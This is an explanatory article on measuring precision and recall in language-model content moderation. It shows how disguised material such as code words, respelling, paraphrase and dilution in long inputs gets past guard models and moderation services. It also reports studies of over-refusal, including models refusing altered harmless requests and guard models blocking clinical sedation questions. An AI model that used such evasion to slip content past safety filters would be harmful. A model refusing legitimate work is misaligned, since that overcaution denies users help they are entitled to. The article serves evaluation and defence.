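# Precision and Recall in Language-Model Content Moderation: Measuring What Disguised Material Gets Through

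## What precision and recall measure in content moderation

Content moderation means checking what people post, and increasingly what AI systems write, against a set of rules and acting on whatever breaks them. Social networks, forums, newspapers with comment pages and companies that run chatbots all do it. The rules, known together as a policy, might forbid threats, instructions for making weapons, or hatred of people for their religion. Human reviewers cannot read everything, so large platforms use software for at least the first reading. That software is now often a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to read and write prose.

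Judging such a model takes two measures that are easily confused. *Precision* is the share of the texts it flags that are harmful. *Recall* is the share of the harmful texts that it flags. A model that rarely flags anything can have high precision and low recall, because nearly everything it flags is harmful but it misses most of the harmful texts. Checking only the flagged texts won't reveal this, since the missed ones aren't among them.

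### What a moderation model receives and returns

A moderation model is any language model that decides whether a text breaks a policy. The three kinds in use are guard models, general models with a policy in their instructions, and moderation services.

Guard models are specially trained to screen the inputs and outputs of an AI system. One example is Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the model receives a description of the task, a list of harm categories and the conversation, and returns a verdict (safe, controversial or unsafe) and the category of harm. It was trained on about 1.19 million examples.

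A general model, which can also answer questions and write code, can do the same job as a guard model if someone puts the policy into its instructions. The prompt in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) contains a platform's community guidelines, its labelling rules and one social media post. The model must choose the single label that fits best, and one of the labels means that the post needs no action. The distinction between general models and guard models is less clear now, though. The model in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) was trained for safety work, but it takes whatever policy the developer supplies and returns a conclusion with its reasoning.

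A developer using a moderation service sends text to a company's servers and gets scores back, without handling the model. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five of these services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's sister company Jigsaw, whose service is called Perspective. Four did not disclose what type of model they run.

On openly harmful text, the best guard models and the best general models perform about equally well. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems, some of them on harmful requests and harmful AI responses, and the best of each kind caught roughly 93 to 96% of the harmful material with few false alarms. The guard models were about five times faster. The test set for requests contained no borderline cases, so these figures are for fairly easy material.

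### Score, threshold and flag

Most verdicts are based on a *score*, the model's confidence that a text breaks the policy, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score is above the *threshold*, the system *flags* the text, meaning it decides that the text breaks the policy. In an example from OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, a frame from a war film scored 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flagged it only for violence.

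Developers can ignore the ready-made flags and set their own cut-offs on the scores, although OpenAI warns that these may need recalibration as it continues to upgrade the underlying model. Platforms decide separately how to handle a flagged post, and may delete it, put it behind an age barrier, stop recommending it or pass it to a person.

With a guard model that answers in words, someone has to dig the score out. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, describe the usual method. Before the model writes its answer it assigns a raw value to every possible next word. Take the value for "unsafe", call it u, and the value for "safe", call it s, and convert the pair into a probability:

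p(unsafe) = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

If u is 2 and s is 0.5, the probability is 0.82, which is high enough for a flag at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

A threshold is of little use with some models. If the deployer prompts a model for only a label, it returns no score, and the deployer can shift its decisions only by rewording the policy. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a study from Meta, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that when models reason before answering, their probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, because the reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the model gives it. One of their remedies is to have the model reason through the same text several times and combine the results.

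The word "harmful" also needs a definition, since it can only mean "breaks this policy". Ding and colleagues built a test set in which half the texts are benign and the rest are split equally among four grades of severity. Their strict rule counts every grade above benign as unsafe, so 50% of the texts are harmful. Their loose rule counts only the top two grades, so 25% of the same texts are harmful. A model that doesn't flag a mildly offensive post is therefore wrong under the strict rule but correct under the loose one.

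### The four possible outcomes

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts, none of them disguised, and 1,000 break its policy. The *prevalence*, or share of posts that are harmful, is 1%. The model flags 900 of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 50 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 (caught) | 100 (missed) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 50 (false alarms) | 98,950 (rightly left alone) | 99,000 |
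| Total | 950 | 99,050 | 100,000 |

All the basic measures come from dividing one of these cells, or a sum of them, by a total:

- Precision is 900 out of 950 flagged posts, or 94.7%.
- Recall is 900 out of 1,000 harmful posts, or 90%. Benchmarks often call it the detection rate or the true-positive rate.
- The *miss rate* is 100 out of 1,000 harmful posts, or 10%. It is always 1 minus recall, and a miss also goes by the name of false negative.
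- The *false-alarm rate*, or false-positive rate, is 50 out of 99,000 harmless posts, or 0.05%.
- *Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that were right: 900 plus 98,950, out of 100,000, or 99.85%.

Precision and the false-alarm rate both depend on the 50 false alarms, but precision is calculated over the posts the model flags, and the false-alarm rate over all innocent posts. One in nineteen flagged posts is innocent, while the model flags about one in two thousand innocent posts, a proportion about a hundred times smaller.

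Accuracy is misleading when harmless posts far outnumber harmful ones. A model that flags nothing scores 99% because it gets every harmless post right, even though it misses every harmful one. Its recall is zero, and its precision is undefined because it has made no flags. The model in the table is less than one percentage point more accurate. If that model's recall fell from 90% to 50%, with the false alarms unchanged, its accuracy would fall only from 99.85% to 99.45%.

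The rows of the table depend on knowing which posts are harmful, and that knowledge comes from human labellers, who make mistakes and disagree. Hartmann and colleagues reread a sample of the texts that the five services had supposedly missed and judged that between 7 and 12% of them, depending on the service, were not hateful. A measured miss rate therefore includes some labelling error, and a small difference between two models may be due entirely to that error.

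### Counts, rates and prevalence

The number of misses depends on traffic and prevalence as well as on the model's miss rate. If traffic doubles and the mix of posts stays the same, the model will miss 200 harmful posts where it used to miss 100, with recall still at 90%. If traffic holds steady and prevalence rises from 1% to 3%, it will miss 300 at the same recall. The count matters to a platform because those posts harm the people who see them, but it is a poor measure of the model's quality.

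Comparing the number of hateful texts a system misses on different test sets can give the wrong idea of where it performs better. Hartmann and colleagues ran Perspective on two sets, each half hateful. On ToxiGen, about 7,800 texts with a good deal of indirect and machine-written hate speech, it missed 75.4% of the hateful texts, or roughly 2,900. On Civil Comments, 50,000 longer and more explicit texts by human writers, it missed 20.9%, or roughly 5,200. Perspective missed more hateful texts on Civil Comments even though its miss rate there was less than a third of its rate on ToxiGen.

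Prevalence affects precision too, in a way that catches out readers of benchmarks. Recall looks only at harmful texts and the false-alarm rate only at harmless ones, so neither moves merely because the proportions change. Precision mixes the two groups:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models. PolyGuard-8B had the most balanced error rates on user prompts, with a miss rate of 9.58% and a false-alarm rate of 9.11%. In that benchmark 57% of the prompts were unsafe, which gives a precision of about 93%. At the same two rates in the running example, where 1% of posts are harmful, the model would catch 904 harmful posts and wrongly flag about 9,000 others, so its precision would be about 9%. The benchmark contains many adversarial prompts, so the model's rates on ordinary posts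 would probably be different. Whatever the rates are, a precision figure means little unless the prevalence is reported with it.

### Moving the threshold

Each threshold gives the model an *operating point*, a particular pair of recall and false-alarm rate. Raising it leaves fewer texts above the line. Lowering it admits more of both kinds. In the running example the results might look like this:

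| Threshold | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 700 | 300 | 10 | 98.6% | 70% |
| As before | 900 | 100 | 50 | 94.7% | 90% |
| Lower | 960 | 40 | 540 | 64.0% | 96% |

Going from the middle row to the bottom one catches 60 more harmful posts but wrongly flags 490 more harmless ones, about eight for each additional harmful post caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged posts. Having a reviewer check eight harmless posts does much less damage than deleting them.

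Google's introductory machine learning course teaches that precision and recall often move in opposite directions. Raising the threshold can never increase recall, because no text that was below the line will rise above it. A Google quiz for the same students says that a higher threshold "typically" increases precision, but it can also lower it. If a small rise in the threshold drops 90 harmful posts from the flagged pile and no harmless ones, precision falls from 900 in 950 (94.7%) to 810 in 860 (94.2%), and recall falls too.

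Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts "controversial" texts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. Strict mode therefore flags everything that loose mode does, plus the controversial texts. Training can also shift the balance between false alarms and misses, without any visible threshold. When the Qwen Team doubled the proportion of safe examples in the training data, the model began to pass borderline texts that it had previously flagged. This may partly explain why the balance differs so much between guard models. Wu and colleagues found that Google's ShieldGemma models had a much higher rate of false alarms than of misses, while Meta's Llama Guard 4 and several other models showed the reverse.

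### Three causes of a miss

A moderation model can miss a harmful text because the policy it has learned does not cover it. OpenAI gives the example of a product-review site that wants to screen out fake reviews. OpenAI's own moderation service has categories for harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Fake reviews fit none of these, so the service would pass nearly all of them, however plainly written. Gaps can also be harder to see. OpenAI explains that a traditional classifier infers its rules from texts that people have labelled safe or unsafe, without being given the policy itself. If those examples leave out a type of harm, the model may not cover it even though the written policy does.

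A model can also miss hateful text by giving it a fairly high score that still falls below the threshold. Perspective's results on ToxiGen seem partly to fit this pattern. It missed three quarters of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the others, yet a randomly chosen hateful text would have outscored a harmless one about 83% of the time. A good deal of the information in the scores was therefore lost when they were converted to flags, and Hartmann and colleagues suspect that threshold settings contributed to the errors. A lower threshold would have caught more hateful texts but also wrongly flagged more harmless ones.

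The remaining cause is disguise. *Disguised material* is harmful text worded so that its intended readers understand it but an automated system is less likely to. It relies on knowledge that the readers share and the system lacks or fails to apply, such as what a group means by an innocent-looking phrase. Disguise lowers recall but barely changes precision. Disguised material overlaps with what researchers call implicit hate speech, which conveys hostility through stereotype, irony or metaphor and without slurs. However, some writers are indirect out of habit and aren't trying to evade a filter. In the sample of misses that Hartmann and colleagues examined, implicit hate accounted for 19 to 28% depending on the service, and unfamiliar ways of naming the target group for another 8 to 15%. Altered spelling, another form of disguise, accounted for at most 3%.

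A tester can investigate the cause of a miss by writing the same message openly and running this *plain version* through the same model at the same threshold. If the model flags the plain version, the wording caused the miss. If it does not, the cause is the policy or the threshold, and the score helps to tell which. A score near zero suggests that the model does not recognize this harm, while a score just below the threshold suggests that the threshold is too high. The causes can also combine. For example, a disguised text might score 0.45 where its plain version scores 0.9. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch both, but it would also flag every harmless post that scores between 0.4 and the old threshold.

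## Why precision stays high while disguised material gets through

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful. When disguise keeps a moderation model from flagging a harmful post, that post doesn't enter the calculation, so precision hardly reflects the miss.

### How little precision depends on recall

Write p for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate. Out of N texts, the model correctly flags R × pN harmful ones and wrongly flags F × (1 − p)N harmless ones. N cancels out, which leaves the earlier formula for precision in symbols:

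precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Recall appears both above and below the line, so when it falls, both shrink. This is easier to see after dividing through by p. Let k stand for (1 − p)F / p, which is the number of false alarms per harmful text in the traffic, whether or not the model catches that text. Then:

precision = R / (R + k)

The running example has 50 false alarms and 1,000 harmful posts, so k is 0.05. At 90% recall, precision is 0.9 / 0.95, or 94.7%. If recall halves to 45%, precision is 0.45 / 0.5, or 90%, a drop of less than five percentage points. With 10 false alarms instead of 50, recall could fall to 9% before precision dropped to 90%.

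For small changes, the percentage fall in precision is about the percentage fall in recall multiplied by (1 − precision). If a model with 95% precision loses a tenth of its recall, it loses only about half a percent of its precision. The more precise a model is, the harder it is to detect changes in its recall from its precision.

A team also cannot calculate recall from precision. Rearranging the formula gives R = k × precision / (1 − precision), but k depends on the total number of harmful texts, including the missed ones, and the team does not know that total.

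### When false alarms are common

This depends on k being small. At 1% prevalence, the guard model PolyGuard-8B would have a precision of only about 9%. Its k is about 9, so halving its recall would nearly halve its precision too. With a model like that, the drop in precision would make the lost recall easy to notice, though most of its flags would be wrong even before the drop.

Balanced test sets can make precision look high even when a model misses many harmful texts. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven safety benchmarks into one test with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, missed 54% of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones, which gives a precision of about 82%. If only 1% of the texts were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of less than 5%.

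Results on real tweets also show that high precision isn't guaranteed. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that no threshold gave both high precision and high recall, and that precision stayed low even among the tweets with the highest hate scores. Most errors were profane or aggressive tweets that did not target a protected group. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached high recall only at very low precision. So a platform gets high precision with low recall only where false alarms are rare compared with harmful posts.

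### The running example with disguised posts

Suppose that some of the 1,000 harmful posts in the running example are now disguised. The model still catches 90% of the plain ones, but only 20% of the disguised ones, and it still raises 50 false alarms. Overall recall is the average of the two rates, weighted by the size of each group. If d is the share of harmful posts that are disguised:

R = (1 − d) × recall on plain posts + d × recall on disguised posts

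With 30% disguised, that is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%.

| Share of harmful posts disguised | Plain posts caught | Disguised posts caught | Missed | All flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 0 | 100 | 950 | 94.7% | 90% |
| 30% | 630 | 60 | 310 | 740 | 93.2% | 69% |
| 70% | 270 | 140 | 590 | 460 | 89.1% | 41% |
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 800 | 250 | 80.0% | 20% |

When the disguised share reaches 30%, misses have tripled, but precision has fallen by only 1.5 percentage points. A reviewer who reads 100 flagged posts would find about seven wrongly flagged instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At 70%, there are nearly six times as many misses as at the start, but the reviewer would still agree with about 89 of every 100 flags.

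The number of flags falls from 950 to 460, which a platform could mistake for a drop in harmful posting. When 70% of harmful posts are disguised, only 34% of the caught ones are, so a team that studies caught posts to learn what harmful posts look like would see mostly plain ones.

The recall figures of 90% and 20% are invented, but real systems show a similar gap between precision and recall. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited the default moderation on the social network Bluesky, which relies on image classifiers and human moderators. They read 1,000 posts that the service had labelled and judged 83.7% of them harmful. They then read 1,000 randomly chosen posts and found 27 harmful ones. The service had labelled six of those and nothing else in the sample, so its precision there was 100% and its recall 22%. Because the sample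 contained only 27 harmful posts, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 40%. Disguise may not have played any part in the misses, since 17 of the 21 missed posts were of kinds, such as rudeness and threats, that Bluesky's human moderators usually see only after someone reports them.

### Disguise as a shift in scores

The running example keeps false alarms at 50 however many harmful posts are disguised. We would expect this because disguise lowers only the scores of harmful posts. A disguised post's score might drop from 0.9 to 0.45, below a threshold of 0.5, so recall falls. Harmless posts are written as before, so their scores don't change and the false-alarm rate stays the same.

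Precision can also fall along with recall. If harmless writers pick up a coded phrase, or if the platform retrains its model to react to that phrase, some harmless texts with the same surface features as the disguised material will score above the threshold, causing more false alarms.

The best direct evidence for a one-sided shift comes from ordinary rewording. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open guard models on replies written by a language model, which also paraphrased each reply several ways. At least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for 36 to 75% of the replies confidently rated unsafe, depending on the guard model, but for less than 1% of those confidently rated safe.

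That is the asymmetry the account needs, but the evidence is thinner than the numbers suggest:

- The paraphrases were ordinary rewordings, with no attempt to evade a filter.
- Percentages such as 50.00 and 75.00 suggest that the unsafe group was small. If confidently unsafe scores were rare, some of them were probably flukes of wording that any paraphrase would have undone.
- A language model decided which paraphrases had kept their meaning. In a check against human ratings, only 64% of the pairs it accepted at its basic setting were close equivalents, so some of the reversed verdicts may have been right.

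The asymmetry also weakened when the paraphrases imitated unusual styles, such as legal prose or pirate talk. The verdict changed for between 6 and 49% of the confidently safe replies, and for one model this share was larger than among the unsafe replies. An unusual style can evidently push harmless text over the threshold too. This matters less on a live platform, because harmless writers have no reason to change their style when others start disguising theirs.

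Some harmful material gets through without any drop in its risk score. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, found that for gambling-related harm the service's risk scores separated harmful from harmless texts perfectly, yet its recommended actions missed 14.4% of the harmful ones, so the fault lay in the step from score to action. Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in 36 unsafe images that Bluesky's automated system had missed. Twenty-two of them had scored at least 0.55 in a relevant category but fell short of the threshold, which was as high as 0.98 for some categories. The other 14 scored highly only in categories that Bluesky's rules ignored.

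### How alteration affects detection and meaning

A message disguised too heavily stops making sense to its readers. "Algospeak" is wording that people adopt to get past a platform's automated moderation while remaining clear to other people. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tried to measure both how well it evades moderation and how well people still understand it.

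The researchers wrote 20 short English sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, all of which OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised as misinformation. One of them altered each sentence in seven different ways, at five levels from about 10% to 50% of the sentence, producing 700 versions. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and some much smaller ones, had two tasks, judging whether a sentence contained misinformation and restoring the altered words. The second task was a stand-in for a reader's understanding.

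As alteration increased, detection fell steadily in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and alteration type, and restoration fell in 33. The type of alteration generally mattered more than the model. For example, GPT-4o-mini still flagged over 80% of sentences at the highest level of one kind of respelling, but missed 80% at the fourth level when code words replaced the originals. A respelled word is usually easier to recognize because it still resembles the original and follows conventions that are common in training data, while a code word has neither clue for a model that hasn't already learned it.

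Detecting a message and understanding it turned out to be partly separate abilities. When a sentence contained a single code word, GPT-4o-mini restored the original word only about 40% of the time but still flagged most of the sentences, presumably because the remaining words were enough to identify them. With some other alterations, models could restore the words but no longer flagged the sentence. Fillies and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that these alterations break up the patterns a model uses for detection while leaving enough of each word to reconstruct it.

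No people took part in either task, which matters most for the claim about lost meaning. Members of a group that has used a code for months will understand it far better than a model seeing it for the first time, so the results probably understate how heavily such a group can disguise its messages. The results may overstate the fall in detection, because the researchers deliberately altered the words that mattered most to the verdict. They also started from sentences that GPT-4o had already flagged, so its detection rate could not rise. All 20 sentences concern a single topic. The test contained no harmless sentences, so it measures recall but not false alarms or precision.

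### Reliance on explicit wording

Language models likely miss some disguised messages because they rely on words that openly signal harm, even though they have read a vast amount of indirect and figurative writing. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, compared three open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on explicit and implicit harm. On a set of social media posts, half of them offensive, Qwen2.5-7B caught 86.6% of the explicitly offensive posts and 59.1% of the implicitly offensive ones. The gap was 13 points for LLaMA-3 and 18 points for Mistral.

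The Qwen result also illustrates the precision formula. Recall fell by more than 27 points between explicit and implicit posts, while precision fell by only 8, from 73.5% to 65.4%. The false-alarm rate works out at about 31% in both cases, as expected if only the harmful posts differ. Even with that many false alarms, precision fell less than a third as much as recall.

Studies of individual errors fit the same explanation. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a classifier missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments in a test set of 4,000. The comments it missed tended to be indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context. Its false alarms were often political or emotional comments containing strong trigger words but no harassment. Hu reports a similar miss by OLMo-2-7B, which passed a statement that called for a group's exclusion without using a slur.

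These comparisons show that models catch less implicit harm than explicit harm. They don't show why, because implicit texts differ from explicit ones in more than vocabulary. People also find implicit texts harder to label, so some of the apparent misses may be doubtful labels. The paraphrase experiment by Pinneri and Louizos comes closer to isolating the effect of wording, because the paraphrases were meant to keep the meaning fixed. It is reasonable to conclude that surface wording affects the verdicts of the guard models they tested, but it is still an inference that the same weakness explains most misses of deliberately disguised material.

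### Missing shared knowledge

A model may also miss a disguised message because it lacks knowledge that the intended readers share. If so, supplying some of that knowledge should raise recall. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea on 2,000 real posts from TikTok and Bluesky, in which two trained annotators had marked every coded expression.

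With only general instructions and a few examples, GPT-5.4 found 48% of the coded expressions, and 79% of its picks were correct. Adding a description of eleven general ways people encode meaning raised its recall to 62% but lowered its precision to 71%. The gain in recall was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (62 to 66%) and DeepSeek V4 (53 to 59%). On 800 Chinese reviews, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 12 to 36%, and its precision also rose.

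Missing knowledge therefore seems to account for some misses, but it is unclear how many. The description covered general ways of encoding meaning, not what particular phrases mean to particular groups, and it may have helped simply by clarifying what the annotators counted as coded. Extra guidance also didn't always help, since two of the four older classifications that the researchers tried slightly lowered GPT-5.4's recall. The task was to find coded language, which is often harmless and which people also use to discuss sensitive subjects that platforms tend to suppress. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether giving a model a group's own vocabulary would raise recall on harmful posts.

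Human readers have trouble without context too. When Singh and colleagues judged posts that Bluesky had labelled, they agreed with 90.9% of the labels on posts that started a thread but only 71.5% of those on replies. They read each reply without the surrounding conversation and often noted that they needed more context. Some of the labels they disagreed with may have been wrong, but others were probably right for reasons that the reply alone didn't show.

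### Dilution by harmless text

A harmful passage may also escape notice because a lot of harmless text surrounds it. Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested this by assembling numbered lists of sentences from three datasets of hate speech, offensive posts and toxic comments, and asking the same three models to return the numbers of the harmful sentences. In the dilution test, they kept the number of harmful sentences the same and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200. They repeated every setting 128 times with different random selections.

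Recall fell as the lists grew longer, for all three models and all three datasets. Precision stayed much the same for Qwen2.5 and Mistral, so checking their flags would have given little sign of the drop in recall. For LLaMA-3, precision fell along with recall.

LLaMA-3's result does not fit the simple score-shift account. The number of sentences it flagged stayed close to the true number of harmful ones, but a growing share of the flagged sentences were harmless. When a model flags as many sentences as there are harmful ones, its precision equals its recall, because both divide the number of correct flags by the same total. Each additional miss then comes with an additional false alarm. So dilution can make a model worse at telling which passages are harmful, as well as lower the scores of harmful passages.

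The models generally found harmful sentences most reliably near the start of the list and least reliably near the end, although Mistral sometimes did slightly better in the middle. The researchers suggest that attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs different parts of its input, causes this pattern. This is a conjecture, because they measured only the models' answers.

The fall in recall is well established for these models and lists, but its size in practice is much less certain. The lists were random collections of unrelated sentences, without the flow of a real conversation or document. Harmful sentences made up at least 5% of the lists, far more than the 1% prevalence in the running example. All three models are small by current standards, and nobody had written the harmful sentences to escape notice.

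### Disguised requests that guard models do catch

Low recall on disguised material is common in these studies but not inevitable. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,100 harmful medical queries in ten categories, including covert poisoning and lethal overdose. Some are direct requests for harmful information, others use a fictional setting, and about 40% are framed as professional or forensic questions. The researchers ran these queries and 1,000 harmless questions from a medical licensing exam through four moderation systems.

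| System | Reported share of harmful queries blocked | Harmful queries blocked (of 1,100) | Harmless questions blocked (of 1,000) | Precision on this test | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 46.0% | 506 | 2 | 99.6% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 98.6% | 1,085 | 74 | 93.6% | 12% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (3B) | 97.5% | 1,063 | 38 | 96.5% | 20% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 98.5% | 1,044 | 53 | 95.2% | 15% |

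The two precision columns are calculated from the counts. OpenAI's service has the highest precision of the four and by far the lowest recall, so anyone choosing on precision alone would pick the system that let through more than half of the harmful queries. Its precision advantage would be much larger in traffic where harmful queries are rare, because the guard models' false-alarm rates of 4 to 7% would then produce far more wrong flags than right ones.

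Harmful queries that the filters missed could still draw unsafe answers from a chatbot. Without any filter, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 38.9% of the harmful queries. That share fell to 22.9% when OpenAI's service screened the queries and to 0.1% when Llama Guard did.

Some of the figures are inconsistent. ShieldGemma's 1,044 blocked queries are 94.9% of the total, lower than the 98.5% that Li and colleagues report, and Granite Guardian's count is also slightly lower than its reported rate implies. An appendix lists a false-alarm rate of 1.3% for ShieldGemma, which would raise its precision at 1% prevalence from 15% to about 42%. The difference in recall between OpenAI's service and the guard models is large whichever figures are used.

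The reason for that difference is less clear. Li and colleagues suggest that the training of OpenAI's service did not adequately cover heavily disguised medical harm. But they do not report moderation results separately for direct and disguised queries, so the service may have missed many direct ones too. Its policy categories may fit some of these harms poorly, or its threshold may be too high.

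The guard models may also have succeeded by reacting to the subject of drugs and poisons more than to harmful intent. Llama Guard wrongly blocked clinical questions about controlling breathing distress in dying patients and about the safe use of sedatives in intensive care. Most exam questions are much less similar to the harmful queries than these are, so a hospital whose staff ask about sedatives and overdoses every day could see much higher false-alarm rates than those in the table.

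## Building a test that shows what disguise hides

The medical test didn't show whether disguise caused OpenAI's service to miss harmful messages. A *paired test* could have shown this by running the plain and disguised versions of each harmful message through the same model. The tester also includes *harmless lookalikes*, innocent texts that share the surface features of the disguised messages, to find out whether the model reacts to harm or to appearance.

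### Fix the written policy

The tester needs to write down what counts as harmful before collecting any texts. Otherwise a miss may only mean that the tester and the model follow different rules.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *GuardSet-X* from more than 150 published policies in eight areas, including social media, finance and law. They extracted over 1,000 specific rules and then generated test texts for each one, so a tester can trace every miss to a rule. On this benchmark, OpenAI's Omni-Moderation service caught 46.9% of the harmful texts about cybersecurity but 0.1% of those about code generation. The gap probably reflects what the service covers, since its categories have no obvious place for insecure or biased code. A paired test of disguise should therefore use only rules that the model is supposed to enforce.

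The policy also has to settle borderline cases. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) studied reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves to express pride or friendship. Llama Guard 3's hate category covers text that demeans or dehumanises people, so a faithful reading would allow reclaimed slurs. ShieldGemma's policy names racial slurs, so a literal reading could forbid them. The same verdict on the same post could therefore be right under one model's policy and wrong under the other's.

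### Collect plain versions

Plain versions can come from real posts, from people who write them for the test, or from a language model. Real posts show how people write, but a model may have seen the public ones in training. Generated texts cost little to produce and can cover every rule, but they may be too easy. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that hate-speech detectors did much worse on human-written samples than on machine-written ones. If the plain versions are machine-written and the disguised ones are human-written, part of that difference will look like an effect of disguise.

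Testers also shouldn't limit the test set to messages that the model already catches. Fillies and colleagues did this with GPT-4o before making their graded alterations. This restriction removes every message that the model would miss with or without disguise.

Many variants of a few messages provide less information than the same number of different messages. In that study, each sentence has 35 variants, so a model that doesn't recognise one claim as false can miss all 35.

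### Obtain disguised versions

One way to build the test is to have people who know a community's habits write disguised versions of plain posts. This gives the tester control over subject and severity, but the writers may invent disguises that nobody uses. The other way is to find real disguised posts and write out what they mean.

Disguised examples are laborious to find. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, read 5,391 Chinese-language restaurant reviews on Google Maps and found 19 that contained coded language, or 0.35%. At that rate, collecting 400 examples would mean reading about 113,000 reviews. Instead, they built a dictionary of known coded phrases, searched a larger collection for them, checked the results by hand and added any new phrases to the dictionary. They repeated this until they found no new ones, which gave them 900 coded reviews.

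A search of this kind tends to miss codes that nobody has listed yet. Models are also least likely to recognize those codes, so the resulting test probably overstates recall. Repetition can also skew recall. The 900 reviews contained 184 different coded phrases, of which 111 appeared only once and one appeared 102 times. A model that recognizes the most common phrase gets credit each time it appears, so recall per phrase is worth reporting as well as recall per text.

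Wan and colleagues also made a kind of paired comparison, asking five models to predict each review's star rating from the original and from a version with the coded phrases replaced by their intended meaning. Decoding reduced the error for four of the five models. For Qwen2.5-7B the mean squared error fell from 1.90 to 1.27, while for DeepSeek-V3.2 it rose slightly, from 0.80 to 0.82. If a tester does the same with harmful posts and the plain version is harsher than the original, the comparison will exaggerate the effect of disguise.

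Platforms often have a more convenient source of test posts in those that got past their filter and that users later reported. A test made only of these understates the filter's recall, because the filter missed every one of them. In the running example, the model catches 900 of 1,000 harmful posts, but its recall on a test made of the other 100 would be zero. Another model that catches only 700 of the 1,000, including 50 of those 100, would score 50% on this test and look far better. Relying on user reports also biases the test, since readers who welcome a hateful post don't report it.

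Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured a similar effect outside moderation. They took four tests of language understanding and common sense and kept only the questions that were hard for a chosen model, repeating this with 18 models. Nearly all models scored lower on the filtered tests, but a model built on the same base as the one used for filtering lost the most. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. The filtered tests contained an unusually large share of questions on which human labellers disagreed, so comparisons between models depended heavily on disputed answers. Testers can reduce this bias by drawing posts from several sources, such as random samples and outside monitoring groups, and recording where each post came from.

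### Check that readers still understand

If the intended readers can't understand a disguised message, a model does no harm by letting it through. Counting such messages as misses understates recall.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed how often automatic rewriting destroys meaning. Nine programs replaced words in film and service reviews until a classifier misjudged whether the review was positive or negative. The 378 people surveyed correctly labelled 88.8% of the original reviews but only 71.9% of the altered ones. Roughly 17 points of the 28% error rate on altered reviews can therefore be attributed to the alteration, and the rest to ordinary error. Accuracy on altered reviews ranged from 55.4%, barely better than guessing, to 87.5%, depending on the program.

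People who disguise their own posts want others to understand them, so they probably lose less meaning than these programs do. A tester still has to check that the meaning survives. Each reader should see only the disguised version, because someone who has already read the plain version will find the meaning obvious. The reader should then say what the post means and whether it breaks the policy.

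Outsiders may not understand a code that group members read easily, and discarding the texts that puzzle them would remove some of the best disguises and inflate recall. Wan and colleagues, who are native speakers of Chinese, found some of the coded reviews hard to interpret. It is safer to recruit readers who know the community, and to set aside the texts they can't decipher instead of deleting them.

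A language model is a poor substitute for these readers because it will reject disguises it can't decode. A similar moderation model would probably miss the same ones, so the test would lose its hardest items.

### Add harmless lookalikes

A model that flags everything has perfect recall, so it will score well on a test made only of harmful texts. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this problem by measuring how often chat models refused requests. They sent the models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics, both in plain text and in an altered form. The table gives the share that each model refused.

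| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, altered | Harmless, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama refused altered harmless requests as often as altered harmful ones, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. A test with only altered harmful requests would miss this and make Llama look like the safest of the four models. Qwen refused slightly fewer of the harmful requests, but its refusals still separated many of them from the harmless ones.

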